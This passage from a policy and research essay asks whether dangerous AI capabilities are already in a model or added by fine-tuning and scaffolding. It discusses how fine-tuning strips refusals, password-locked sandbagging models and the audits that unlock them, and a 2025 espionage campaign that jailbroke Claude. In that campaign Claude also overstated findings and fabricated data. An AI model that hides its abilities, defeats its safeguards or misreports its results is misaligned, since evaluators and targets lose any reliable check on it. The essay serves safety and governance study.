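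A model that "withstood" fine-tuning may still have learned something from it. Stephen Casper, one of the paper's two lead authors, put the result too strongly in a University of Oxford press release, saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". Kyle O'Brien, the other lead author, was more careful, acknowledging in an online summary that fine-tuning can improve the filtered model's performance but leaves it well below the unfiltered model's.

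This is the clearest case of a capability that someone would have to add. They would have to supply both the hazardous training material and the means of training, much as someone making a spiked bat has to supply the nail. O'Brien and colleagues think that finding good material may be the real obstacle. They concede that 10,000 training steps is not very many, since anyone who can run a hundred can run thousands more at little extra cost. But the stand-in material they used and its tests had cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material could be much harder to assemble.

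Supplying relevant text in the prompt was an easier way round the filter. The team prepared 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard unaided but trivial with a summary of a relevant scientific paper. The filtered models answered well when given the summary. Adding circuit breaking to these models prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text used together.

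The result shows that a model can use hazardous information without having learned it in training. It doesn't show that the filtered models were as useful as informed ones, because the questions required little more than reading comprehension. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper and O'Brien, who also led this study, write with colleagues that they know of nobody who has directly compared ignorant and informed models with search tools on complex real tasks. Human experts search their own subject better than novices do, so an informed model may well have an advantage.

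OpenAI also filtered gpt-oss's training data, but with a very different result. It removed some hazardous material with a filter from GPT-4o, an earlier model, and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model whose biology data had not been halved, once both models had stopped refusing. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text. But o4-mini may have had the same filter, so the comparison tests only the halving.

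Casper and colleagues treat the two papers as evidence that the results of filtering depend heavily on how developers do it, and complain that developers rarely disclose how much data they removed. A model trained on half as much text about a subject still has some knowledge of it. A developer's statement that it filtered the data is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks a capability.

Filtering training data also seems to work better for keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model than for preventing harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data without toxic text were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. They suspect this is because technical knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, whereas being rude or willing to help with a crime requires no precise knowledge.

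The experiments were limited to models that were much smaller than gpt-oss, had not been trained to follow instructions, and answered test questions rather than carrying out projects. It is uncertain whether a filter would leave the same gap in a larger model's knowledge, since a larger model might infer more from the remaining data.

### Losing refusals by accident

Fine-tuning can also remove refusals unintentionally. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, a June 2025 study from Canada's National Research Council, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models on ordinary questions and answers. The training data contained no safety-related questions. The team then gave each model 440 unsafe requests, on subjects from hate speech to unqualified medical advice, and counted how many it fulfilled.

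Compliance rose substantially in every case, but the size of the rise depended partly on chance. In the most extreme case, models trained with the same data and settings fulfilled anywhere from 73% to 82% of the requests, and the only deliberate difference between their training runs was the random seed.

The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but it links to versions without "Instruct" in their names, which are normally base models. If the team used those, the models had few trained refusals to lose, and some of the rise may have come from learning to answer questions. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier experiments that support the general finding, in which a chat version of Meta's Llama 2 became less safe after training on primary-school mathematics, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave more harmful answers after training on ordinary instructions.

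When the researchers trained one model on its own answers to the same questions, its compliance with unsafe requests rose far less. The new content, rather than retraining itself, seems to cause most of the increase. However, compliance is not the same as capability. The scoring counted one hate-speech request as fulfilled even though the altered model's response was essentially harmless.

Harmless fine-tuning can also help show whether a capability was already present. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on general text unrelated to biology. The models protected only by circuit breaking soon regained their scores on the hazardous biology questions, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The general text can't have taught the first group the biology, so those models must already have had the knowledge. The research group EleutherAI, which helped produce the study, says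 in its article *Deep Ignorance* that common safeguards mostly suppress what a model knows. A capability that doesn't reappear might still be present, however, and finding it can take much more deliberate elicitation.

If Ormerod and Laird are right about the accidentally broken bottle, a hospital or small company that weakens a model's refusals in this way has not made a weapon. But people can see that a bottle has broken, whereas Fraser and colleagues think most well-intentioned developers probably do not know that their fine-tuned model is less safe than the original. A legal rule that depends on the intention of whoever altered the model would spare these developers, but it would give them no reason to check whether the model had become less safe.

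### Safeguards meant to survive alteration

Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that remain in place when an outsider retrains the model, with limited progress. Casper and colleagues wrote in a March 2026 review that developers of these methods often report resistance to training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams attack the same methods, the best last for several hundred training steps, and many fail within dozens. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge.

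Qi (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, had warned that tests of these defences can easily make them look more durable than they are. This caution applies to the 10,000-step figure in *Deep Ignorance*, which comes from the developers' own attacks, though the developers tried more kinds of attack than many earlier teams and published the models so that others could try to break them.

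Safeguards outside the weights protect an open-weight model even less, because a user who runs the model can leave them out. Few attackers need to do any training themselves. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Anyone can download one of these copies, and the original developer cannot reliably withdraw them.

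Trained refusals look a lot like the blocked barrel of a starter gun, which Congress did not treat as a real obstacle to conversion. Data filtering is stronger, but perhaps not by enough to change the legal comparison. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Under the American gun-kit rule, that time and expense would be trivial, and the argument that a model is not readily converted would depend on how hard the right training material is to obtain. The rule counts the availability of other necessary parts, so a lawmaker could take that difficulty into account.

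How much dangerous capability a person uncovers by removing safeguards also depends on the model. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues tested two families of open models, ranging from half a billion to 405 billion weights, for dangerous biological, chemical and cyber capabilities. The difference in these capabilities between models with and without safeguards grew with model size. A small model may have little dangerous capability even without safeguards, so a safeguard that is adequate for it may be inadequate for a larger model from the same family.

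This is a good reason for developers to test an altered version of a model before publishing its weights, as OpenAI did. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported malicious fine-tuning tests before release.

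## Can "already in the model" be measured?

OpenAI altered gpt-oss to find out how dangerous it could become, and the result depended partly on how hard the company tried. A team with more data or better software might have gotten higher scores from the same weights. A claim that a capability is or isn't already in a model is therefore incomplete unless it states how much effort went into looking for it.

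### A capability at a budget

One way to make the claim precise is to define C(M, b) as the highest score that model M can reach on a task with any procedure within a budget b. The procedure might be a better prompt, repeated attempts or some fine-tuning, and the budget might count money, attempts, training examples or hours of skilled work. A capability is then present at budget b if C(M, b) reaches a threshold fixed in advance. This definition is not an accepted standard.

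C(M, b) can rise or stay level but never fall as b grows, because a tester with a larger budget can still use any procedure that a smaller budget allows. The definition is useless without a limit on b, because someone with enough money could overwrite every weight in M with the results of a fresh training run, and almost any model of adequate size would then have almost any skill. Repeated attempts raise the same problem. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that with an astronomically large number of attempts, even choosing words at random would produce a correct solution.

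A limit on b is not enough either, because a procedure within that limit can still supply the skill. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) consider a model that has to translate French words into English. If the prompt includes a French–English dictionary, a good score is no evidence that the model knows French. They count a model as having a capability only if it performs well under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not effectively provide the capability. Fine-tuning data can also provide the capability, just as the dictionary does.

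This is why testers need a weaker reference model, R. Suppose a week of fine-tuning raises M's score on a test to 70%. If the same fine-tuning raises R's score to 68%, the training probably supplied most of the skill. If R stays at 20%, M must have contributed something the training did not. The comparison is only as reliable as the evidence that R lacked the skill before fine-tuning. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* would make unusually good references, because they differ from their unfiltered counterpart mainly in the biology text left out of their training data, but few developers will train a second model from scratch for this purpose.

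Even a careful test gives only a lower bound on C(M, b), because the definition covers every procedure within the budget and testers can try only the ones they think of.

### Hiding a skill and recovering it

For an ordinary model, nobody knows the true value of C(M, b), so it is hard to tell whether an elicitation method has found everything. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding known skills in a model. They trained it to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one otherwise. They then tried to recover the strong performance without the password, using performance with the password as the benchmark.

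The main experiments used models with about 7 billion weights and covered programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On the tasks that required long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. The models came close to their full performance on everything except explaining errors in code, where Greenblatt and colleagues think the demonstrations were hard for the models to imitate.

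Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also unlocked the others, even when the researchers had locked each branch with a different password. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model surpassed that model but often remained far below its own hidden level, however many demonstrations it received. This is a problem for anyone testing for a skill greater than their own.

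Reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, recovered most of the performance on the two coding tasks. It did much worse on mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak one, because there were almost no correct answers to reward.

A lock added by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to undo. To check this, the researchers trained very small models on a toy task with the lock in place from the start. These models could still be unlocked, but they needed two to four times as many examples as models locked by fine-tuning. Hidden skills that arise naturally could still be harder to find, since the researchers had trained their models to be good at the hidden task, which probably made the skill easier to bring out.

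Hofstätter and colleagues continued this work with locked models in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Taylor, Black and colleagues applied it to a 70-billion-weight model in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which describes a contest at the UK's AI Security Institute. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team did not know which models were locked, but had a weaker model for comparison and up to 16 demonstrations from a stronger one. Prompting was unreliable, but training on one correct demonstration of the test restored full performance in every locked model.

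Training the model on demonstrations of a different test, on which it was not underperforming, did not remove the lock. Neither did training it to stop refusing, which was the first step in OpenAI's method. A model that answers every question may still answer some badly, so testers also need to train it on the dangerous task itself, as OpenAI did for biology.

The single demonstration sometimes also raised the scores of unlocked models. These were false alarms for Taylor and colleagues, who were trying to identify the locked ones. They still count as findings for C(M, b), because an unlocked model that improves after one example also had the capability at a budget of one example. The definition measures how much effort it takes to obtain a skill, whatever the reason the model wasn't showing it. Only four of the ten models in the practice round and the main contest were locked, and the researchers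 had locked them deliberately, so the study can't establish how often one demonstration would be enough in other cases.

### Counting the information that training adds

If one example restores a skill, the example can hardly have contained it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this intuition into a measurement. Before each training example, the model gives the correct answer some probability, and an improbable answer takes more bits to encode. An answer with a probability of one half costs one bit, and an answer with a probability of one eighth costs three. The researchers add up these costs over the first pass through n examples, then subtract what n new examples would cost with the finished model:

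EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ is the number of bits needed to encode answer yᵢ to question xᵢ, using the model as it stood just before training on that example, and L_test is the average number of bits the finished model needs for a new example. Suppose 100 training examples take 150 bits in all, and the finished model needs half a bit for each new one. The excess description length is 150 − (100 × 0.5) = 100 bits, which is roughly how much the model learned that carries over to new cases.

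When training greatly improves performance, very few bits suggest that it elicited a skill, and many bits suggest that it taught one. Few bits with no improvement show only that the model learned nothing useful. For example, if the answers in the training data are random, the measure stays near zero however long the training lasts.

One of the paper's examples helps explain how so little information can have such a large effect. "4" and "a simple addition problem" are both correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?". A model that can give either response may need only one example to show it which is wanted.

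*Bits That Count* applies the measure to several families of models and reports that eliciting a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead counts the weights that are trained. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half the gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

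These results are the best evidence that the line between uncovering a skill and adding one is not arbitrary. A gap of several orders of magnitude in the number of bits gives people a sensible place to draw the line, whereas any line would be arbitrary if the number rose smoothly from the easiest skill to the hardest. However, Donoway and colleagues show that the number of bits also depends on the training method, so a different method can give a different figure for the same model and data.

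### More reliable, or newly able?

Models can perform some tasks only occasionally. Developers often improve such skills through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2025 about whether this training gives a model new reasoning ability or only makes it use its existing ability more often. The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI's biology results, because the company used reinforcement learning to modify gpt-oss.

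The dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶). If fine-tuning raises its success rate to 40%, the model will seem to have gone from almost useless to fairly capable on a test that allows one attempt. But the original could already solve the problem, and fine-tuning may have made it more reliable without adding any new skill. The tuned model reaches the same 92% after five attempts instead of 256.

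The saving can matter a great deal in practice, because repeated attempts help only someone who can recognise a success and tolerate the failures. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but a novice with 256 laboratory protocols, only one of them correct, is not much better off than before. b should therefore include the resources needed to check answers.

Yue and colleagues compared base and trained models, most with 7 to 32 billion weights, on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as k grew. The table shows one model's results on 821 difficult mathematics problems as training continued.

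| Reinforcement learning steps | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's score on one attempt, but the number of problems it could solve within 256 attempts fell by about 40. The untrained model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt averaged 10.2% but varied widely between problems. If it had been 10.2% on every problem, the model would have solved practically all of them in 256 attempts, so it must have had almost no chance on many and a good chance on others.

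Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 elementary problems that a base model rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. On a set of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23, including all 19 that the trained model solved. They concluded that reinforcement learning doesn't extend the range of problems a model can solve beyond that of its base model, whereas distillation from a stronger model does.

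Even their own data didn't fully support that conclusion. When they compared six training algorithms on the 821 problems, three scored above the base model at 256 attempts, by less than a point. All six scored above it on an easier test.

*ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite effect. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as showing that prolonged reinforcement learning can widen the range of problems a model solves in unfamiliar areas where the base model performs poorly.

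Two studies from 2026 partly reconcile these findings. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that most ordinary training goes to problems the model can already solve. Training typically samples eight answers to each problem. If even one is right, the model is probably almost certain to succeed within 256 attempts, so more practice on that problem can barely improve its chance of doing so. The extra practice does make the model repeat its most common approaches, and it can lose rarer ones that worked on other problems.

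The team tracked problems that a 7-billion-weight model had failed 256 times in a row. During ordinary training the model became able to solve some of them, but it became unable to solve a larger number of others, so the total fell. When the team trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, the total rose above the base model's on two hard tests. A refined version of the method raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 53.3% to 63.3% on a 30-problem competition, a gain of three problems, but made almost no difference on the other three tests.

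Nguyen and colleagues found the same trade-off in a smaller model. Training on hard problems helped it solve some that it couldn't solve before, but long training also made it forget how to solve easier ones. The forgetting can outweigh the gains in mathematics, where the base model is already good, but there is less to forget in an unfamiliar subject. This would explain why *ProRL* found an improvement and Yue and colleagues found a decline.

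It is still doubtful that the newly solved problems required a new skill. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time, so some problems counted as unsolvable may have been solvable, but only rarely. Chen and colleagues examined this sampling noise, but no finite run of failures can prove that the chance was zero. On the hardest problems, their most successful training had no correct answers to reward and could only discourage wrong ones. That would more plausibly make a rare solution more common than teach the model a method it had never used.

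Researchers who study models' internals disagree too. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active by the end, and treats them as newly built. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) studies arithmetic errors and concludes that training changes a model's outputs but leaves its internal representations of those errors largely unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning stay very close to their starting point, much closer than models trained on worked examples.

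*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a third possibility, that training builds new abilities by combining simple skills the model already has. Whether the result counts as new depends on whether assembling existing parts counts as altering them. The same question arises with improvised explosive devices, and more data on models will not settle it.

The evidence now suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing skills more reliable, and sometimes lets a model solve problems that the base model could not solve with a realistic amount of compute. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and fairly small models, and Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not hold at larger scale.

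### Budgets and ready conversion

The budget b is similar to the factors American regulators use to decide whether someone can readily convert a kit into a gun. Both describe the work needed to turn an object as supplied into one that can do harm.

| Legal factor | Counterpart in b | What the experiments suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Attempts or training steps | At a 1% success rate, 256 attempts give about a 92% chance of success |
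| Expertise | Skill in training models and in recognising good answers | Weak demonstrations left much of a hidden skill unrecovered in Greenblatt and colleagues' tests |
| Equipment and expense | Computing power and the number of weights trained | Training 10 to 100 weights can close up to half the gap to full fine-tuning |
| Availability of other parts | Correct demonstrations or specialist text | One demonstration was enough for every locked model in Taylor and colleagues' contest |

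"Readily convertible" fits these results better than "intrinsic or added". A skill that appears after one demonstration and one that appears after months of specialist training are both absent from the released model's ordinary behaviour, and both require someone to change the weights. But they present very different risks. Donoway and colleagues note that people with few resources may be able to elicit a latent capability, while having to teach the model a new one is a higher and more predictable barrier. A regulator deciding whether a developer may publish a model's weights needs to know how high that barrier is.

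Where a dangerous capability came from still matters for assigning responsibility, and comparison with a reference model can help to establish it. Suppose a small company fine-tunes an open model and the result is dangerous. Most of the capability came from the company's data if the same data would have made a much weaker model equally dangerous, and from the original developer if the data would have done little for the weaker model.

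Ready conversion is also harder to test in a model than in a gun. Britain's police could show that blank-firing pistols were convertible by converting some, and eliciting a capability from a model is equally conclusive proof that it is there. Failing to elicit it is much weaker evidence that it is absent, because someone else may find a better prompt or training method. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats part of this problem as a comparison between the labour and skills of testers and those of likely misusers. Testers who have worked less hard or know less can't safely conclude that the misusers would fail too.

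A law based on b would need a threshold or a benchmark to avoid the complaint of vagueness that Judge O'Connor upheld in his August 2026 ruling on the gun-kit rule. No single number will be enough, because money cannot always buy expertise or a scarce set of demonstrations. A lawmaker could instead name a standard set of procedures and an agreed reference model. The benchmark would need regular revision, because once somebody publishes an altered copy of an open model, everyone else can download it instead of converting the model themselves. A developer's finding that a model was hard to convert may therefore be out of date a month after release.

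## Whose capability is it when a model needs tools?

People can get more from a model without changing its weights by improving its scaffolding, which researchers often call a harness. A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs some scaffolding to do things like open a web page or run a program.

Scaffolding can add an outside ability to a model, as a calculator does. It can also manage the model's own work by controlling what information the model keeps, how often it may retry and when it must stop. Managing the work seems like using an unaltered ordinary object more skilfully. Adding an outside ability is more like assembly, and the closest physical case is an improvised explosive device built from harmless parts. A pistol kit is less similar because its parts have little use besides making a pistol, whereas a web browser is useful for almost anything.

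If assembling counts as altering, an attacker who connects a model to hacking tools has made a makeshift weapon without changing any of the parts. Justice Thomas would presumably disagree, since he denied that anything outside an object could change what the object was. He would be right that the tools don't change the model's weights. But a bank under attack faces the model and the tools together, so it hardly matters to the bank which part supplied the skill, although this matters a good deal to anyone who has to decide which part to control.

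### Measuring a tool in training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure how much such additions help. To compare improvements on unrelated tests, they converted each one into the extra training compute that would have produced it.

Suppose a developer trains a model with compute C, and adding a tool raises the model's score on a test. Let C′ be the compute needed to train a model that reaches the higher score without the tool. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that, on this test, the tool helps as much as training with five times the compute.

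One of their examples is Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a translation system and a few other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain from tools was equivalent to multiplying Toolformer's training compute by more than 20. Access to a translator barely improved Toolformer's translations, so the gain there was a factor of about 1.

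Toolformer's weights had changed, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. LATS is a purer case. In this scaffold, a model tries several approaches to a problem, tests them and reflects on its failures. On a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. Each answer also took about 80 times as much compute with the scaffold.

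Most of the additions Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5, and some were above 20. They had little confidence in any single figure because they relied on other researchers' published results, which may overstate the benefits of the technique being promoted. A gain can also be large only because extra training does little to improve performance on that particular test. The measure fails if no model can do the task without the tool, because then no amount of training compute can match the tool's effect. This is true of many of the most worrying tasks, such as breaking into a live network. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing scaffolds with one another instead, but in 2023 there was little data for this.

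### The same model in different scaffolds

Some of the largest measured effects come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scores 13.3% on the public games with the benchmark's own software and 38.3% with two memory settings turned on. The benchmark's software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. The two settings kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves.

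ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, then tested a newer model both ways, on games that are not public. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that at the maximum level of reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 98.6% with one that preserved its reasoning. At the low level, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. The second scaffold therefore raised the score by about 36 points when the model reasoned at length and by about 80 points when it reasoned briefly.

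It would be strange to credit the memory settings with solving the puzzles, because OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and the standard scaffold had taken that away. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, accepted much of this. According to The Decoder, he considers general-purpose settings fair if nobody developed them for the benchmark and every customer can use them.

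However, memory doesn't always decide whether a model succeeds. In *When the harness decides success*, Lencevicius (2026) gave a small OpenAI model 200 artificial tasks in which it needed a particular fact late on, after the scaffold had deleted it. When the model could look the fact up again, it succeeded every time, though with more effort. When it couldn't, its success rate fell to 7.5%, about what guessing would achieve.

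In programming, where a model can usually reread the files, the choice of scaffold often matters less. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared three scaffolds with two models on 50 tasks. Pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, although the tokens used per solved task differed 40-fold. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% of the problems in one software test with a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of code and 77.6% with a far more elaborate one. But *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that the same model's score on another software test rose from 45.9% to 55.4% with a change of scaffold.

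The most thorough of these comparisons, *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), ran five open-weight models in each of five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. On average, the choice of model explained 58% of the variation in scores and the scaffold 12%. Another 12% came from particular models suiting particular scaffolds, and the rest was variation between repeated runs.

Some of the results behind those averages are odd. The table shows how often three of the models completed web browser tasks, such as resolving a denied insurance claim, using scaffolds made by OpenAI and Anthropic.

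| Model | With OpenAI's Codex | With Anthropic's Claude Code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 11% | 10% | −1 |
| Qwen3.6 | 42% | 47% | +5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 26% | +26 |

OpenAI's open-weight model completed none of the tasks in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, but about a quarter of them in a competitor's. Anyone who tested it only with Codex might have concluded that it lacked the capability.

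The scaffolds in this study seem to have affected the model's persistence more than its knowledge. On the calculation and record-searching tasks, the scaffolds usually differed much more in how often the model delivered an answer than in how good the answers were. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues removed a tool that kept a written plan in front of gpt-oss-120b. The model's median number of steps on browser tasks fell from 176.5 to 63, and its success rate fell from 18% to almost zero.

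### Pokémon and protein design

A new model may also not need help that its predecessors needed. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that earlier Claude models had struggled to play the video game *Pokémon FireRed* even with elaborate scaffolding that supplied additional tools. Fable 5 finished the game from screenshots alone, without maps, navigation aids or extra game-state information. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has also beaten the game with a vision-only scaffold. An evaluator who had attributed the ability to navigate to the old scaffold would have had to attribute it to the weights a model or two later.

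Better models don't always gain less from scaffolding. When Anthropic let its models keep notes in files while playing another game, *Slay the Spire*, the notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as the older Opus 4.8's.

Protein design is an example of a model gaining from specialised tools. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, with protein-design and bioinformatics software but no human assistance, matched or beat skilled human operators. It chose where on each target a new protein should attach, selected and ran the design programs, and recovered when something failed. Nine of the 14 targets yielded strong candidates for drug design.

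Much of the ability to design proteins lies in the software, just as a French–English dictionary in a prompt contains most of the French. But skilled people already had access to such software. Mythos 5 could replace the person who knew how to operate it, and people with that skill may be scarcer than the software.

In follow-up work in August, Anthropic also gave the models expert knowledge, in a single long prompt explaining how to run a design campaign. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview then worked on 16 targets for 24 to 48 hours each without a human making any design decisions. Like the filtered models that could answer biology questions from a summary, these models could use knowledge they were given. Adaptyv, the laboratory that tested the designs, says the different Claude versions received similar prompts and the same publicly available tools. Keeping the tools the same allows a fair comparison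 between models, but it can't separate the models' contribution from that of the tools.

### Why the credit cannot be divided

A small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a weak model and a strong model attempt some dangerous task, with and without tools.

| Success rate (invented) | Without tools | With tools | Gain from tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 2% | 5% | 3 points |
| Strong model | 10% | 60% | 50 points |
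| Gain from the stronger model | 8 points | 55 points | |

Going from the weak model alone to the strong model with tools adds 58 points. If the tools are added first, they account for 3 points and the better model for 55. If the better model is added first, it accounts for 8 and the tools for 50. The results give no reason to prefer either order. Three points come from the tools regardless of the model and eight from the model regardless of the tools, but the other 47 appear only when the strong model has the tools.

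One can split those 47 points by convention. Wang and colleagues use a standard formula in which a score is the overall average plus a model effect, a scaffold effect and an interaction:

score = μ + α(model) + β(scaffold) + γ(model, scaffold)

Their version also has a term for variation between runs. With the invented numbers, the overall average is 19.25%. The strong model's average is 15.75 points above that, and the average with tools is 13.25 points above it, so the formula predicts 48.25% for the strong model with tools. The actual figure is 60%, so the interaction is 11.75 points. The model accounts for 44% of the variation, the tools for 31% and the interaction for only 25%, even though most of the improvement required both. Averaging counts half of the joint gain toward the model and half toward the tools. The 12% interaction in the medical study may understate joint credit for the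 same reason.

With real components too, the apparent contribution of one depends on which others are already present. Lencevicius tried to explain a 63-point gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 scaffolds for one Google model on four games. Summarising old moves closed 43% of the gap, and giving the model back its earlier reasoning closed the remaining 57%. But summaries combined with an invitation to take notes closed 86% without the earlier reasoning, leaving only 14% to attribute to it. These figures are rough, since most rest on one run per game.

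Sometimes the model writes its own tools. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, Astra built a separate set of programs for each game, including a maze solver to which it later added rules for combat. ARC Prize describes these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, but the model wrote those tools. When models had to build the whole scaffold, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, found scores ranging from zero to nearly perfect across 27 attempts. In other cases the credit belongs to a human programmer. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, warns that people can raise a model's score by writing game-specific strategies into the scaffold, without making the model better at anything else.

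Deciding what to control probably doesn't require dividing credit exactly between the model and its tools. If the tools are ordinary software that anyone can download, it makes sense to take them as given and ask what the model adds. In the invented example, an attacker who already has the tools goes from 5% to 60% by obtaining the strong model. If the model is already public and the tools are rare, the tools take the same attacker from 10% to 60%, and they become the better thing to restrict. This is the ordinary idea of uplift. The better thing to restrict can therefore change when the model or the tools become easier to get, even if neither is modified.

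### The 2025 espionage campaign

A cyber espionage campaign run with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was an assembly of this kind. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group and says that it succeeded against only a small number of its targets. According to the company, every phase of the attack needed the model's general ability, its capacity to act in long loops with little supervision, and its access to software tools.

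The technical report allows a rough division of the work, though not of the credit.

| Source | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| Human operators | Choice of targets and approval of the main escalations; about 10 to 20% of the effort |
| Claude | Most of the searching, coding and sorting of stolen data; about 80 to 90% of the tactical work |
| Ordinary software | Mostly open-source tools made for security testing |
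| The group's own software | Connections between Claude and the tools, and a record of progress from one phase to the next |

Anthropic says that the group's own programming joined parts together rather than creating novel capabilities. The campaign combined these mostly lawful parts with a jailbreak that got past Claude's safeguards. Of the three weapon classes, a makeshift weapon is the closest fit, if assembly counts as alteration.

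The 80 to 90% figure is Claude's share of the work, not of the capability, and Anthropic inferred it partly from the speed and number of requests. Skilled hackers could already do the same things with the same public tools, only much more slowly and with more people. Claude mainly supplied labour, and not always reliably. It frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic nevertheless thinks that less experienced groups could now attempt attacks on this scale. These groups may have lacked the cheap skilled labour that Claude can supply.

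### Is safety a property of the model?

If capability belongs to a combination of model, tools and user, safety might too. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued something close to this in their essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They compare trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on what somebody does with it, and the model doesn't have that information. An email designed to trick an employee may be an ordinary message about a deadline, with the malicious content on a web page that is never shown to the model. The model could refuse all such emails only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly need help with ordinary laboratory work, so a model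 could reliably avoid helping only by refusing all bioengineering questions. They conclude that the main defences should be outside the model, for example in email scanners and account monitoring. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

Later events support much of this. During the espionage campaign, Claude lacked the full context of what it was helping with, and Anthropic says it eventually detected the activity because it was sustained. Account monitoring can reveal a sustained pattern that a model can't see when answering one request. Anthropic later diverted most biology and chemistry requests away from Fable 5, which is almost exactly what the essay said a cautious developer would have to do, and acknowledged that the block was broader than it wanted.

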